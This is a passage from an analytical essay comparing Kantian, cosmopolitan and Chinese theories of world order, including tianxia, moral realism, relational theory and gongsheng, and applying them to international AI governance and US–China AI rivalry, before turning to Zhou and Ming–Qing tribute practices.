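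The third article gives individuals a "cosmopolitan right" to hospitality. A country may turn strangers away if this won't cause their death, but it may not treat peaceful visitors as enemies. Visitors have no right to settle. Kant used this principle to condemn European colonizers, and he thought China and Japan had been wise to keep them out.

Kant also feared that if one power absorbed all the others into a universal monarchy, its laws would weaken as its territory grew, and it would become a "soulless despotism" before collapsing into anarchy.

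Scholars disagree about whether the league was Kant's final goal. Kleingeld (2006) argues in *Kant's Theory of Peace* that Kant saw the league as the only acceptable way to reach a federal "state of states". Countries must join this federation freely, because people who already live under a legal order should have a say in any larger order that governs them, even if their present ruler is a tyrant. Kleingeld compares a forced federation to a government that frees an abused wife from her marriage and then marries her to a better man it has chosen. The comparison also applies to tianxia, because a world order that benefited everyone could still wrong the people it was imposed on.

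### Does Kantian peace need shared values?

Zhao objects that Kant's peace works only among states with similar values, religions and political systems. Kant's text clearly supports the part about political systems, since he wanted all states to have the same kind of constitution, although Kleingeld points out that the league can form before they all do.

Kant didn't require a common religion. He expected religions to differ and to provide pretexts for war, and his article on hospitality is about meetings between distant peoples. He also didn't rely on good character. He claimed that even a "nation of devils" could organize a state if they were intelligent enough, because well-designed institutions would make their selfish aims check one another.

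Zhao has a better case on values. Kant hoped that peoples would gradually come to agree on principles, and he wrote in a note that there is only one religion, valid for everybody, and that the various creeds are its historical vehicles. Many believers would reject that description of their faith. Zhao's alternative, which he calls compatible universalism, doesn't require them to accept it. It is a method for letting different philosophies and values coexist without giving any of them final authority.

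The historical record also supports part of Zhao's charge. Democracies have very rarely fought one another, but they have been no more peaceful towards non-democracies than non-democracies have been towards each other, as Kleingeld notes. Kantian peace does seem limited to countries that share a political system, but it is much less clear that they must also share a civilization. Huntington placed India, Japan and the United States in three different civilizations, and they have not fought one another since all three became democracies. Both world wars, by contrast, began in Europe, largely between countries with a common religious heritage.

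Zhao's own precedent also poses a problem for his argument. In his 2018 essay, he wrote that perpetual peace had proved possible under the Zhou dynasty, in a region that was mostly culturally homogeneous. In Berlin, he credited the Zhou's success to accommodating many cultures. If the 2018 essay is right, the only tianxia system in history never had to keep peace among very different cultures, which is the test he says Kant fails.

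In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls, one of the most prominent later Kantians, extended Kant's proposed peace to "decent" peoples, who are not liberal but don't attack others, respect a short list of basic human rights and consult their members. His example was an imaginary Muslim country that reserves high office for Muslims but tolerates other faiths. Rawls agreed with Kant that a world government would become either a despotism or a fragile empire. His society of peoples still has an outside, because it excludes "outlaw states" and allows force against some of them.

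Jürgen Habermas thought Kant's league was too weak because nothing legally bound its members to keep the peace. From the 1990s onward he proposed a reformed United Nations with the power to prevent wars and massive violations of human rights. States and continental blocs would negotiate over issues such as energy and finance. He kept the world layer small because people of different cultures already share outrage at massacres and wars of aggression. Zhao doubts that reasoned discussion can settle deep conflicts, yet his own world layer covers energy, finance, the internet and AI as well as peace. It would therefore need more agreement among civilizations than Habermas's.

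Zhao told the Berlin meeting that Rawls's theory suits only developed societies made up of liberals. That criticism applies better to Rawls's earlier work on justice within one country than to *The Law of Peoples*, and Neuhäuser told Zhao that he had treated Rawls rather roughly. Zhao also attacked the best-known idea in the earlier work, the "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for their society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls thought they would accept inequalities that help the worst off. Zhao argued that risk-averse people would instead choose equal shares for everyone, which he called the "communist solution" (translated).

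That is true only if the total is fixed. Suppose people can choose between a system that gives everyone 5 and one that gives the worst off 6 and everyone else 9. A risk-averse person will choose the second, because its worst result is better. Moving from equality to the second system is also a Confucian improvement, so Zhao should prefer it too.

### World citizens and world governments

At the Berlin meeting, Celikates surveyed the varieties of cosmopolitanism, the view that all human beings belong in some sense to one community. He divided its political forms into two types.

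Global justice cosmopolitanism holds that we are all citizens of one world and so belong in a common system of distributive justice, which determines who gets what. Celikates took this definition from the political philosopher Simon Caney. Some defenders of this view argue that trade and other global systems have already made everyone interdependent. Others start from the equal dignity of human beings and treat a person's nation, class and race as accidents of birth.

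Global democracy cosmopolitanism is concerned with who decides, and calls for world political institutions, possibly including a government, a parliament and a court. Its supporters usually favour a federation that spreads power widely, to avoid the despotism Kant feared.

The two can come apart. A generous world dictator could distribute wealth fairly, and a world parliament could vote to let poor countries starve.

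Celikates considered tianxia a genuine cosmopolitan ideal that starts from neither the nation state nor the isolated individual. Zhao accepted that tianxia and cosmopolitanism overlap but named two differences. First, tianxia has no world citizens, people who belong only to the world and have lost their local identity. He called the world citizen a fiction, since nobody can be a citizen of a world that doesn't yet exist politically. Second, tianxia adds a layer above existing states rather than creating a single world state.

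The first difference is smaller than it looks. Few cosmopolitans want people to give up being Brazilian or Catholic, and Kant's world citizen is only someone with a legal claim on foreign countries. Zhao's system also gives people such claims, because it makes everyone a party to the world constitution and requires respect for each person's rights. People in his system would therefore be world citizens in the legal sense.

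Whether tianxia is a world state depends on how the term is defined. The most careful definition of a world state comes from a political scientist who thinks one will form.

### Wendt and the struggle for recognition

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) called Alexander Wendt perhaps the most influential American theorist of international relations, and treated his work as a sign that world government was returning to mainstream scholarship. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. It would need three things:

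- Countries no longer regard one another as physical threats.
- They treat an attack on one as an attack on all.
- They accept binding decisions about the use of force.

Wendt's world state wouldn't need a single army or a single leader, and countries could keep control of their own culture, economy and local politics. He thinks the European Union is already close to meeting his requirements for its region. By his definition, tianxia would be a world state if its central authority could lawfully use force against the United States or China and they couldn't lawfully use force on their own. If the central authority couldn't lawfully use force against them, tianxia would be closer to Kant's league.

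The driving force in Wendt's theory is a struggle for recognition, an idea he takes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Recognizing people in this sense means accepting them as independent persons with rights under a common law. Wendt argues that people want recognition as much as they want security, and will sometimes die for it. He concludes that any order that denies recognition to some of its members is unstable in the long run.

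He describes five stages:

1. States recognize no rights in one another, and the strong may conquer the weak.
2. States recognize one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. States settle their disputes peacefully, but don't have to help a victim of aggression.
4. States defend one another, but each may still leave the arrangement.
5. A world state makes recognition enforceable.

Rivalry also pushes states to develop more destructive weapons, so the struggle becomes more damaging at every stage before the last. Wendt admits that the step from stage 4 to stage 5 is the hardest to explain, because collective security seems to give everyone what they want. He answers that a state with the right to leave could do so, rearm and decide that foreigners no longer count. Even while it stays, foreigners' safety depends on its goodwill, and he thinks recognition that a state can withdraw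 at will isn't really recognition.

The great powers have the least to gain from joining a world state. Wendt expects them to give in eventually because dangerous weapons will spread to small states and groups that resent them. He answers Kant's fear of despotism by arguing that a world state that denied equality to some people would face continuing resistance, so it wouldn't be a stable end point. He adds that the present system is already despotic towards foreigners, since a powerful state can kill them without answering to them.

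This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't make a world state inevitable. Wendt concedes that unequal orders have lasted for long periods, and a ruler with AI surveillance might be able to suppress resistance for much longer. His argument about the great powers also assumes that dangerous technology spreads. If the most powerful AI stays in a few data centres in two countries, their advantage over everyone else could grow. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), which includes a reply from Wendt, Vaughn Shannon objected that human agency leaves the outcome open. Wendt (2015) was still defending the claim. In 2003 he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, not the 200 that Jebari and Adler attribute to him, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

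Unlike Wendt, who relies on conflict, Zhao relies on attraction. He thinks a successful centre draws its neighbours in through its culture and the benefits of belonging, like a whirlpool. Kant's mechanism is similar. He hoped that a powerful and enlightened people would form a republic that other states would want to join, and he had France in mind. According to Kleingeld, Kant reportedly even hoped that Napoleon would bring perpetual peace. In Berlin, Zhao named Napoleonic France as one of two chances Europe had missed to become a whirlpool, because France fought its neighbours when it could have organized something like the European Union.

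The difference between attraction and recognition matters when people prosper under someone else's rule. Suppose an empire makes both itself and its colony richer every year but gives the colony no say in its laws. Each year's growth is a Confucian improvement, and on Zhao's account the colony has a good reason to stay. Wendt would expect it to rebel. Twentieth-century history mostly supports him, because a majority of the world's people lived in empires in 1945 and most of those empires broke up within a few decades. A world AI authority that gave poor countries cheap medicines but no vote on its rules would have the same weakness.

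### Autonomy and rights on credit

In *Berlin debates*, Feger objected that the tradition behind tianxia has no place for the person who demands recognition. Kant starts from autonomy, the capacity of individuals to give themselves the moral law. Political freedom depends on autonomy, and so does responsibility, since we can't hold people to account for acts that weren't their own. Feger argued that the Chinese tradition instead defines people by their relationships and the duties and care that go with them. Its rules are mostly ethical norms and rituals, and its moral model is the ruler. Confucian ethics could therefore be used to keep autocrats in power.

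Zhao largely agreed. He said that traditional Chinese philosophy treats the person as a unit of life and moral experience but not as a bearer of political rights. He said that the lack of autonomy had brought China many disasters, and that Chinese philosophy should import the idea because a good society can't do without it. He told another speaker that the absence of autonomy was a serious defect in Chinese thought.

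But Zhao didn't want autonomy to be the only foundation. Under Kant's categorical imperative, people should act only on principles that they could will as a law for everyone. Zhao would add a second kind of imperative, for the rules that speakers must share to communicate, and a third for relationships, in which each side's good depends on the other's. He didn't say which should prevail when they conflict, as when a daughter's choice of career or husband would damage her relationship with her family. Kant would have a clear answer, but Zhao's would depend on how much weight he gives autonomy.

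His theory of rights gives some indication. In the scheme he defended in Berlin, which goes back to his 2007 article on "credit human rights", people have every right from birth but lose any that they violate in others. He makes rights conditional because he thinks rights and duties should balance. He considers duties more basic, because my duty not to kill you implies your right to live, whereas your rights don't imply any duties of your own.

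The credit has the clear advantage of protecting babies and people with severe disabilities, who may never be able to perform any duties. They are protected because they receive their rights in advance and don't violate anyone else's.

Forfeiture is harder to defend. Every legal system takes some rights away from criminals, usually their liberty. But international law doesn't allow every right to be taken away, and it forbids torturing even torturers. Under Zhao's rule, torturers would lose their right not to be tortured and murderers would lose their right to life, yet Zhao says he supports abolishing the death penalty. He could reply that nobody has to torture or kill criminals who have lost these rights, but then the criminals depend on other people's mercy. His main example is a murderer who gets only seven years in prison, which he calls a moral disaster. A longer sentence would solve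 that problem without making human rights conditional.

Someone also has to decide who has violated what, and may get it wrong. An official accused of denying others a fair trial still needs one, if only to contest the accusation. So at least the right to a fair trial has to be unconditional.

A different Confucian theory avoids this problem. *A Confucian Conception of Rights and Its Applications*, a study from City University of Hong Kong, describes rights as a fallback that protects people's basic interests when affection and community ties fail. Under Zhao's theory, rights may disappear in that situation. The study also argues that Confucianism conflicts with the idea of natural rights but fits Rawls's more practical approach to human rights.

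### Five points of comparison

The main differences among the theories are easier to see side by side.

| | Kant's league | Global democracy | Wendt's world state | Tianxia system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic unit** | Free citizens, organized in states | Individuals as world citizens | Individuals and groups, including states | Relationships among people and states |
| **Source of legitimacy** | Laws that citizens could consent to | Democratic decisions in world institutions | Members who accept its authority and one another's equality | *Minxin*, with a public vote and expert committees |
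| **Individual rights** | Innate freedom at home, hospitality abroad | Equal political rights at the world level | Equal legal standing that the world state enforces | All rights at birth, on credit |
| **Enforcement** | None over member states | World institutions, usually federal | Binding on all, perhaps through national armies | A world authority with unspecified powers |
| **Exit or dissent** | States may refuse to join, or leave | Opposition, elections and courts | No secession, but politics continues | No outside, and no stated means of appeal |

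A world order's power to enforce its rules is connected to whether states can leave it. Kant can let states leave because he gives the league no power over them. Wendt doesn't let them leave, so that enforcement is possible, and offers equal recognition in return. Zhao doesn't let them leave either, but it is much less clear what dissenters get in return.

Celikates objected that deciding what harmony requires is itself a political act. This objection matters most for these dissenters, because no standard fixed in advance can settle their case. Celikates added that if Zhao relied on the superior knowledge and virtue of a Confucian elite, he would give up his claim to offer a political order that includes everyone.

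Zhao conceded that a definition of the common good based on one political or ethical view would just be more politics. He hoped to avoid this by basing values on ontology, specifically on the conditions under which different things can coexist. But people disagree about ontology too. A Christian who believes that God created each soul separately won't accept that coexistence comes before existence. Even those who accept it can disagree about whether a particular dam or AI system threatens coexistence. The other theories don't remove such disputes, but most of them include a fuller account of how the losing side can continue the argument.

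### One country's training run

Suppose a democracy of 80 million people, 1% of the world's population, wants to train a very powerful AI system. In a referendum, 60% of its voters approve. Experts elsewhere put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and think it would kill a tenth of humanity. The rest of the world wants a ban.

Kant's first safeguard was republican government, which he trusted to be careful because the people who choose a war also suffer its consequences. That safeguard fails here because only 80,000 of the 8 million expected deaths would be in the country that voted. Its citizens would receive most of the benefits and bear a hundredth of the risk. Kant's reasoning would seem to require the consent of everyone at risk, but his league could offer only mediation, arbitration and a treaty that the country was free to refuse.

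Rawls's category of outlaw states doesn't fit either, because a reckless democracy hasn't attacked anyone or abused its own people. Habermas could let his world organization act if he counted the training run as a threat to peace, like a weapon. Otherwise he would leave the matter to negotiation.

A global democracy could impose the ban. The country would be heavily outvoted, but it could challenge the decision in a world court and campaign to reverse it. Supporters of global justice would also want the country to share in the benefits of safer AI developed elsewhere. Wendt's world state could enforce the ban and stop the country from seceding to avoid it. But the ban would last only if the same limit applied to the United States and China. Otherwise, the smaller country's people would see the ban as proof of their lower standing and would have a reason to keep resisting.

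In a tianxia system, the world's voters and both expert committees would probably support the ban. Zhao's theory implies that the country should then be offered something better than its own project, such as access to a safer shared system. This could work well and would be much cheaper than force. But such offers could also encourage other countries to announce dangerous projects just to be paid for cancelling them.

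If the country refused the offer, credit human rights would be little help. Its engineers would be exposing others to a risk of death, but they wouldn't yet have killed anyone, so it is unclear which rights they would lose. The 40% who voted against the project would have violated nobody's rights, so forfeiture couldn't justify cutting off the whole country's electricity.

Suppose the country's scientists find evidence that the real risk is one in a million, and the system could prevent many more deaths than it would probably cause. They would have to persuade the same committees that supported the ban. Zhao distinguishes what people want from what they need, so the committees could easily dismiss the country's continued support for the system as a mere want. As a remedy, the ban could lapse after two years unless the voters and committees renewed it, and the dissenting country could choose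 some of the scientists who review the evidence. Zhao's principles don't rule this out, and it would let the losing side reopen the question without leaving the tianxia system.

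## What Chinese international relations theories say about AI rivalry

Zhao's tianxia system doesn't exist yet, so his theory does little to predict what the United States and China will do about AI. Other Chinese theorists try to explain how states behave now. They use some of the same classical texts as Zhao, but none of their three main theories relies on a world authority.

### A school that some of its members reject

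In 1987, Chinese officials and scholars at a seminar in Shanghai called for a national effort to build China's own theory of international relations. According to *Reconceptualizing International Order* (Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller, 2024), early attempts relied heavily on Marxism. In the late 1990s, Chinese scholars took up the English School, a group of theorists mostly based in Britain who study the rules and customs that states share. The English School offered an alternative to American theories, took history and culture seriously, and showed that a school named after a country could win recognition abroad.

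Qin Yaqing and others then called for a "Chinese School". *Forum* (Lu, Ren and colleagues) is a 2024 exchange between Chinese and Western theorists. In it, Barry Buzan, a prominent member of the English School, argues that the label at first described no existing school and was meant to get Chinese scholars to make theories instead of only learning and applying Western ones. He thinks the label succeeded so well that they could now drop it.

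Some Chinese scholars never accepted the label "Chinese School". Yan Xuetong and his colleagues at Tsinghua University prefer their own name for their work. Yan and Tang Shiping both think that theories of international relations should be universal, and Tang makes no particular effort to draw on Chinese thought. The introduction to the forum adds that the English School is only one approach among many in England, so it would be strange for a country as large as China to have a single school.

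Outsiders usually count Yan as a member anyway because he draws on ancient Chinese philosophers. Zhao's membership is also uncertain. Xiong and colleagues treat tianxia as one of four Chinese theories, but Lu and colleagues list three branches and don't give tianxia its own.

### Yan and the power that others can rely on

Yan's moral realism starts from anarchy, as most realist theories do. States may use force to get what they want, and their power largely determines their position. Yan's addition is that a great power rises or falls with the quality of its leadership. He describes four types:

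- A humane authority practises the values it professes.
- A hegemony applies one standard to its allies and another to its rivals.
- A tyranny disregards morality to preserve the power of its institutions.
- An "anemocracy" disregards it for the leader's personal benefit.

Yan classes the United States under Franklin Roosevelt, for example, as a humane authority and Nazi Germany as a tyranny. To lead, a state needs at least strategic credibility, which is a reputation for keeping its word to other states. Countries support a power they can rely on, and their support gives it the legitimacy to reward states that keep the rules and punish those that break them. Rivalry can therefore improve how great powers behave, because they have to compete for followers.

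Zhao wants an institution that can overrule the strongest states, while Yan wants the strongest state to behave well enough that others follow it. Yan's approach is much easier to bring about than a world constitution, but it leaves nobody to restrain the leader if its behaviour gets worse.

*A Bipolar World is More Likely Than a Unipolar or Multipolar One* (Yan, 2015) predicted that China and the United States would become the two poles of the international system. Yan (2018) expected China to be the junior superpower. *Bipolar rivalry in the early digital age* (Yan, 2020) dates the start of the rivalry to 2019 and says it differs from the Cold War because digital technology has replaced ideology as the main driver of competition. An essay in China-US Focus similarly argues that neither side can win in the digital age by converting other countries to its political system.

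The forecast of two poles has held up well in AI, where the leading companies are American and Chinese. However, the forecast depends on comparing the two countries' power with everyone else's, as any realist would, so its success doesn't test Yan's claim about morality, which concerns whom other countries will follow.

The following predictions are inferences from his theory. Suppose a country can buy access to one of two AI systems, worth 10 and 8 a year. It sees a 30% chance that the supplier of the better system will cut it off and a 5% chance that the other supplier will. If losing access leaves it with nothing, the better system is worth 7 a year on average and the weaker one 7.6, so it should choose the weaker one. Moral realism therefore predicts that a power can gain partners in AI without having the best technology.

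Export controls slow a rival, but they also remind other buyers that their supply depends on politics. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and it fits Yan's definition of a hegemony when it exempts its allies. Nearly any state with export controls would also fit, because the purpose of such controls is to treat rivals differently.

Yan's theory offers some hope for cooperation on safety. In 2013 he published an article called "Strategic Cooperation without Mutual Trust". If ideology isn't driving the rivalry, neither government has to defeat the other's political system, and the two could agree on shared dangers while still competing for first place. Verification would be difficult, however. Yan thinks cybersecurity is becoming the core of national security, and a government that agrees will hesitate to let a rival's inspectors near its data centres.

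### Qin and the relationship that comes first

Qin (2016) argues in *A Relational Theory of World Politics* that mainstream Western theory depends on individual rationality, an idea taken from Western culture. He replaces it with relationality, treating states as "actors-in-relations" whose identities and interests depend on their ties with others. A state's decisions therefore depend partly on whom it is dealing with. For example, the United States worries far less about British nuclear weapons than about North Korea's much smaller arsenal. Qin mainly describes how states choose, unlike Zhao, whose relational rationality is a rule for how they should.

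Qin also thinks Western theorists are led to expect conflict by a habit of thought he finds in Hegel, in which a thesis and its antithesis struggle until a synthesis replaces them. He prefers the *zhongyong* dialectic, in which opposites depend on each other and can change into each other. It is named after the Confucian doctrine of the mean and influenced by the Daoist idea of yin and yang. Yang (2019), reviewing the 2018 book in which Qin develops the theory, calls this a "both/and" logic in contrast to "either/or". Under this logic, two countries could compete in earnest to sell AI systems while sincerely warning each other about dangerous ones.

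Qin sees order as a continuing process of negotiation and adjustment. His examples include the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members meet often and rarely coerce one another. Zhao puts coexistence before individual existence and wants institutions that reflect that priority. Qin holds that the individual and the collective define each other, and he has no particular final arrangement in mind.

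In his theory, trust comes from a record of moral conduct within a relationship, which offers an answer to the assurance problem that Müller raised with Zhao. Inspectors let rivals in an AI race exercise restraint with less trust, but a good relationship could make them trust each other more.

If this is right, regular talks on AI are valuable even before they produce an agreement, and technology controls do harm beyond their effect on chips, because they damage the relationship a safety agreement would depend on. Countries with close ties to both powers should try to avoid choosing between them. These are also inferences, since Qin's theory is not about AI.

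But governments can base trust on conduct only if they can see it. ASEAN's governments can observe one another's tariffs and border posts, whereas a secret training run may leave no sign until the model is finished. Relational governance should therefore work less well for AI than for trade, at least without inspection. Close ties can also fail. Guzzini, who engages with Qin from the perspective of other Western theories in *Relationalism(s) unpacked engaging Yaqing Qin's theory of world politics* (2024), has questioned whether closeness produces cooperation, citing the rivalry between China and the Soviet Union. The two were allies with a common ideology in 1950 and fought on their border in 1969.

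### Gongsheng and living with differences

*Gongsheng* (共生), or symbiosis, means living together. Hu Shoujun, a sociologist at Fudan University in Shanghai, brought the idea into Chinese social science, and Jin Yingzhong applied it to international relations in 2011. Jin started from the premise that no state has all the resources it needs, so states must depend on one another.

Ren Xiao, the theory's best-known author in English, distinguishes two ways states can live together. In "homogeneous symbiosis", states cooperate because they are alike, and strong states press the others to become more like them. Ren thinks this describes the American-led order and explains many of its conflicts. In "heterogeneous symbiosis", states keep their differences and benefit from them. Xiong and colleagues compare this to an orchestra, which needs players of different instruments.

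This resembles Zhao's concept of compatibility, but gongsheng theorists favour non-intervention and expect peace without a world government, whereas Zhao would give a world body power over states. Su Changhe, another member of the group, has called for "partnerships, not alliances".

Applied to AI, the theory would support two or more national systems of AI side by side, with common standards only where they interact. Each government would regulate its own companies. A safety agreement would probably cover warnings about accidents and limits on military uses, without judging how a state uses AI at home. This is an inference from the theory, but it fits the lesson about autonomy that Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew from their AI race games.

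Non-intervention makes inspection harder, though. A government could invite foreign inspectors without giving up its sovereignty, but the theory gives it no strong reason to. This matters most for the most dangerous systems, where a mistake in one country could harm everyone else.

Mutual dependence is also less reassuring than the theory suggests. Ren compares gongsheng to the botanist Anton de Bary's concept of symbiosis, which included parasitism. When one country designs the best chips and another needs them, they depend on each other unequally, and the supplier can use this imbalance to coerce the other. Ren could criticize such a supplier for still thinking in terms of blocs, but that criticism would not predict what the supplier will do.

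### What would tell the theories apart?

Liu and Tan's (2026) survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, explains that realists generally treat AI as a strategic asset that states will fight to control. Realists expect arms races and security dilemmas, in which one state's precautions make another feel less safe. Wang (2025), in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, sees a "digital security dilemma" emerging between China and the United States. Liberals put more hope in institutions, shared rules and the benefits of cooperation.

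The table compares these expectations with those of the Chinese theories. Its entries are inferences, except for the general positions of realists and liberals on rivalry and institutions.

| | Partners and alliances | Technology controls | A safety agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yan's moral realism** | Countries follow the more reliable power | Likely, but can cost the user followers | Possible without trust |
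| **Qin's relational theory** | Ties vary, and many countries keep both | Damage the whole relationship | Grows out of repeated contact |
| **Gongsheng theory** | Partnerships without blocs | Waste the benefits of difference | Narrow, and respectful of sovereignty |
| **Ordinary realism** | States balance against threats | Normal between rivals | Unlikely if either side could gain a lead by cheating |
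| **Liberalism** | Shared institutions and trade create ties | Costly to both sides | Possible with monitoring and clear benefits |

Zhao's theory isn't in the table because it is a proposal. Xiong and colleagues take its idea of the internalization of the world to mean that resources, technologies and knowledge are non-exclusive. If they are right, a tianxia system would have no chip controls, but it would need an exception for AI that can help design viruses, since sharing such AI with everyone would create the danger that Zhao wants to prevent.

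Events up to late 2026 fit several theories. Realists would expect the American chip restrictions. The founding of WAICO fits Yan's account of states competing for followers, but liberals also expect states to build institutions. Qin's theory can explain the September agreement between Washington and Beijing to talk about AI as the start of a better relationship, and gongsheng theory can explain it as cooperation between different political systems. A realist can point out that agreeing to talk committed neither government to much and that neither gave up any capability.

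Better evidence would come from cases where the theories disagree:

- Yan's theory gains support if countries repeatedly choose a weaker but more reliable AI supplier, after allowing for price and military pressure.
- Qin's gains support if better relations lead to restraint that existing inspections and payoffs can't explain.
- Gongsheng theory gains support if AI agreements between democracies and autocracies last as long as those among democracies.

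Other scholars in China who write about AI are more pessimistic than these theories might suggest. *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, from Tracking People's Daily, translates and comments on an interview in the Communist Party's main newspaper. Xue Lan of Tsinghua observes that governments reached climate agreements in a friendlier period, whereas AI arrived during a great-power rivalry, so the leading countries are "competitors" and not "cooperators". Tang Shiqi of Peking University adds that AI is hard to regulate because data and algorithms flow freely and have no clear "anchor point". In the translator's reading, all three scholars see very little room for a grand bargain at present. They propose starting with limited projects, such as controls on military AI and systems for health care and disasters, and prefer to work through the United Nations.

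In the interview, Tang and Song Guoyou, of Fudan, both worry about AI companies, which control the models that governments use and may resist regulation, but Yan, Qin and the gongsheng theorists all build their theories mainly around states. Justin Rosenberg, another contributor to the 2024 forum, has complained that the Chinese School has nothing to say about capitalism. This is a serious omission for AI, because a company may race against a rival in its own city even when the two governments want to slow down.

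### Bringing people back in

States aren't the only actors that matter, and they may not be the rational agents that theorists usually describe. Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun (2025) argue in *人工智能与国际关系学* ("Artificial Intelligence and International Relations") that international relations scholars have long studied something like artificial intelligence without noticing. In their view, scholars leave feeling and conscience out of their accounts of states and leaders, treat what remains as a machine for maximizing interests, and then talk about the machine as if it were a person.

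Modern AI makes this assumption harder to defend. The perfect optimizer used to be an ideal that real leaders failed to reach. People can now build powerful optimizers but find them dangerous, and developers try to make them safer by training them on feedback from ordinary, imperfect people.

Tang and Pang think AI lacks two Confucian qualities: *ren*, or humaneness, and *zhi*, the wisdom to judge what a particular situation requires. They think it can imitate both but can't experience either. They find similar ideas in Aristotle and Rousseau, so their argument doesn't depend on a distinctively Chinese way of thinking. If governments let AI make decisions about war, they will remove the people who might refuse.

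Tang and Pang's main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They credit the peaceful outcome partly to individuals at sea and in the air who followed their own judgement at critical moments, as well as to the clever threats or balance of power that theorists often cite. The best-known case supports them only in part, because human judgement nearly caused a disaster before preventing it. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo and had to persuade the captain not to do so.

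The example still counts against removing people from such decisions, because a second person with the power to object can catch the first one's mistake. It also shows a weakness in the two-player games used to study AI races, which leave out the engineer who refuses to start an unsafe training run. Tang and Pang's article gives a reason to put human beings at the centre of AI governance, but it offers little basis for forecasting whether governments will do so, because it doesn't explain when leaders or engineers will act on conscience.

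### Criticisms of the methods

Critics often accuse the Chinese School of cultural essentialism, the assumption that a culture has a fixed character that explains what its members do. They usually cite Qin's contrast between a relational China and a rational West. In the exchange that Lu and colleagues published, Beate Jahn points out that the School's main concepts also exist in Western thought. American realists such as Reinhold Niebuhr wrote about morality, and feminist theorists start from relationships. Qin also translated Alexander Wendt's best-known book into Chinese.

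Liu and Tan's work is an example of how the problem can affect research on AI. They attribute the speed and legitimacy of China's AI programme largely to a "Sage-King" tradition, in which people accept strong leadership towards an ideal society. They conclude that China's AI policy is less about global dominance than "inward-looking self-actualization". Yet by their own account, Chinese technology policy shifted from military industry to markets in 1978 and towards security in 2012. An ancient tradition can't by itself explain these two changes. Nor should we assume that China will always prefer relationships to formal rules, since it has accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the 1990s.

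Qin replies that distinguishing two traditions doesn't make them opposites, and that he sees them as complementary. Other defenders say that scholars outside the West may need to exaggerate their distinctiveness for a while to be heard. This is a reasonable defence of the label, but it doesn't make the exaggerated claims true. Their better argument is that Western theories also came from particular places and periods, so scholars should test those theories' supposedly universal claims on Chinese history too.

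The theories are also hard to test. Guzzini finds that Qin uses relationalism as an account of what exists, a theory of how politicians act, a guide to understanding Chinese policy and a strategy for diplomacy. Evidence against one of these may not count against the others. Qin (2024) replies that the theory's apparent tensions may disappear under the *zhongyong* dialectic, which doesn't divide things into opposites. That may answer the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if good and bad relations are each a phase of the other, almost any turn in US–China relations will fit.

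Moral realism is easier to test, provided that researchers rate a state's leadership before they know whether others will follow it. If they call a state a humane authority because it has gained followers, no evidence could count against the theory. Yan says his theory applies to any major power and its advice concerns what is most likely to succeed, so it would take a long series of exceptions to refute it. Xiong and colleagues object that the theories don't adequately explain why a state would behave morally when it could gain more by behaving badly. Lu's *The Chinese School of IR Theory* (2024) accepts that the School needs criticism from Western scholars to develop further.

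The last main criticism is that state support gives scholars a reason to reach conclusions that the government likes. Xi Jinping has made an "autonomous knowledge system" for China one of his major projects in the social sciences. In *A Chinese Theory of International Relations, on China's Own Terms*, published in the Party's top theoretical journal, Ren wrote that people shouldn't equate international relations theory with Western theory. *The Construction of the Chinese School of International Relations*, a 2024 discussion by Ren, Ji and colleagues, came out of a state-funded project on the theory, practice and international promotion of the "community with a shared future". Buzan warns that foreign readers will discount theories that seem to represent the government's views.

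Jahn replies that power has shaped Western theory too. British and American scholars once wrote about how to run colonies, and the US government wanted academic help after the Second World War. This is a fair point, but it is a reason to check both sets of theories for bias rather than excuse either. One useful check is whether scholars under the same political pressure all reach the same conclusion. Zhao and Ren disagree on sovereignty, at least. Zhao would strengthen world institutions until they could bind even China, while Ren would protect states from such interference, so Beijing could not follow both.

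## What imperial Chinese history shows about inclusion and hierarchy

Zhao and Ren disagree about sovereignty, but both appeal to a Chinese past in which, they believe, many peoples lived together without giving up their differences. History can show whether rulers who claimed to rule all under heaven kept the peace, whether other peoples accepted their claims freely, and whether anyone could belong as an equal, though it cannot show whether a future tianxia system would work. Little evidence survives from the early Zhou, whereas officials of the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties recorded wars and embassies year by year.

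### The Zhou king and his lords

The Zhou kings kept a royal domain, and the lords who ruled the surrounding states owed them tribute, soldiers and visits to court. At the Berlin meeting, Zhao called this network of one centre and many dependent states an invention of genius, though imperfect.

The members of this network were far from equal. Mencius, writing in the fourth century BCE, put the royal domain at a thousand *li* on each side and the largest states at a hundred. By these figures, the king would have had a hundred times as much land as his greatest lord. Mencius added that nobody could know the details, because the lords had destroyed records that hindered them. Most of the lords were also the king's relatives. The philosopher Xunzi wrote in the third century BCE that the founders set up 71 states and gave 53 to the royal clan.

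The Zhou founders relied on force as well as kinship. After conquering the Shang, they spent about three years putting down a revolt by Shang loyalists and some of the young king's uncles. Outsiders could sometimes gain a place in the Zhou order, and the southern state of Chu, which northerners regarded as half barbarian, became one of the strongest states. But according to the ancient historian Sima Qian, a ruler of Chu declared himself king after the Zhou king refused his request for a higher rank.

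### How tribute worked

After 221 BCE, emperors governed China through officials they appointed. They dealt with many foreign rulers through the practices that historians call the tributary system. These varied by country and period, but under the Ming and Qing a neighbouring king would typically go through the following steps:

1. When he came to the throne, he sent envoys to ask the emperor for investiture, or formal recognition. The emperor replied with a patent of office and a seal.
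2. He adopted the Chinese calendar and dated his letters to China by the years of the emperor's reign.
3. He sent missions at intervals that depended on his country's rank.
4. His envoys kowtowed and presented local products, and the emperor gave them gifts in return, often of greater value.
5. The envoys and the merchants who travelled with them could then trade under licence.

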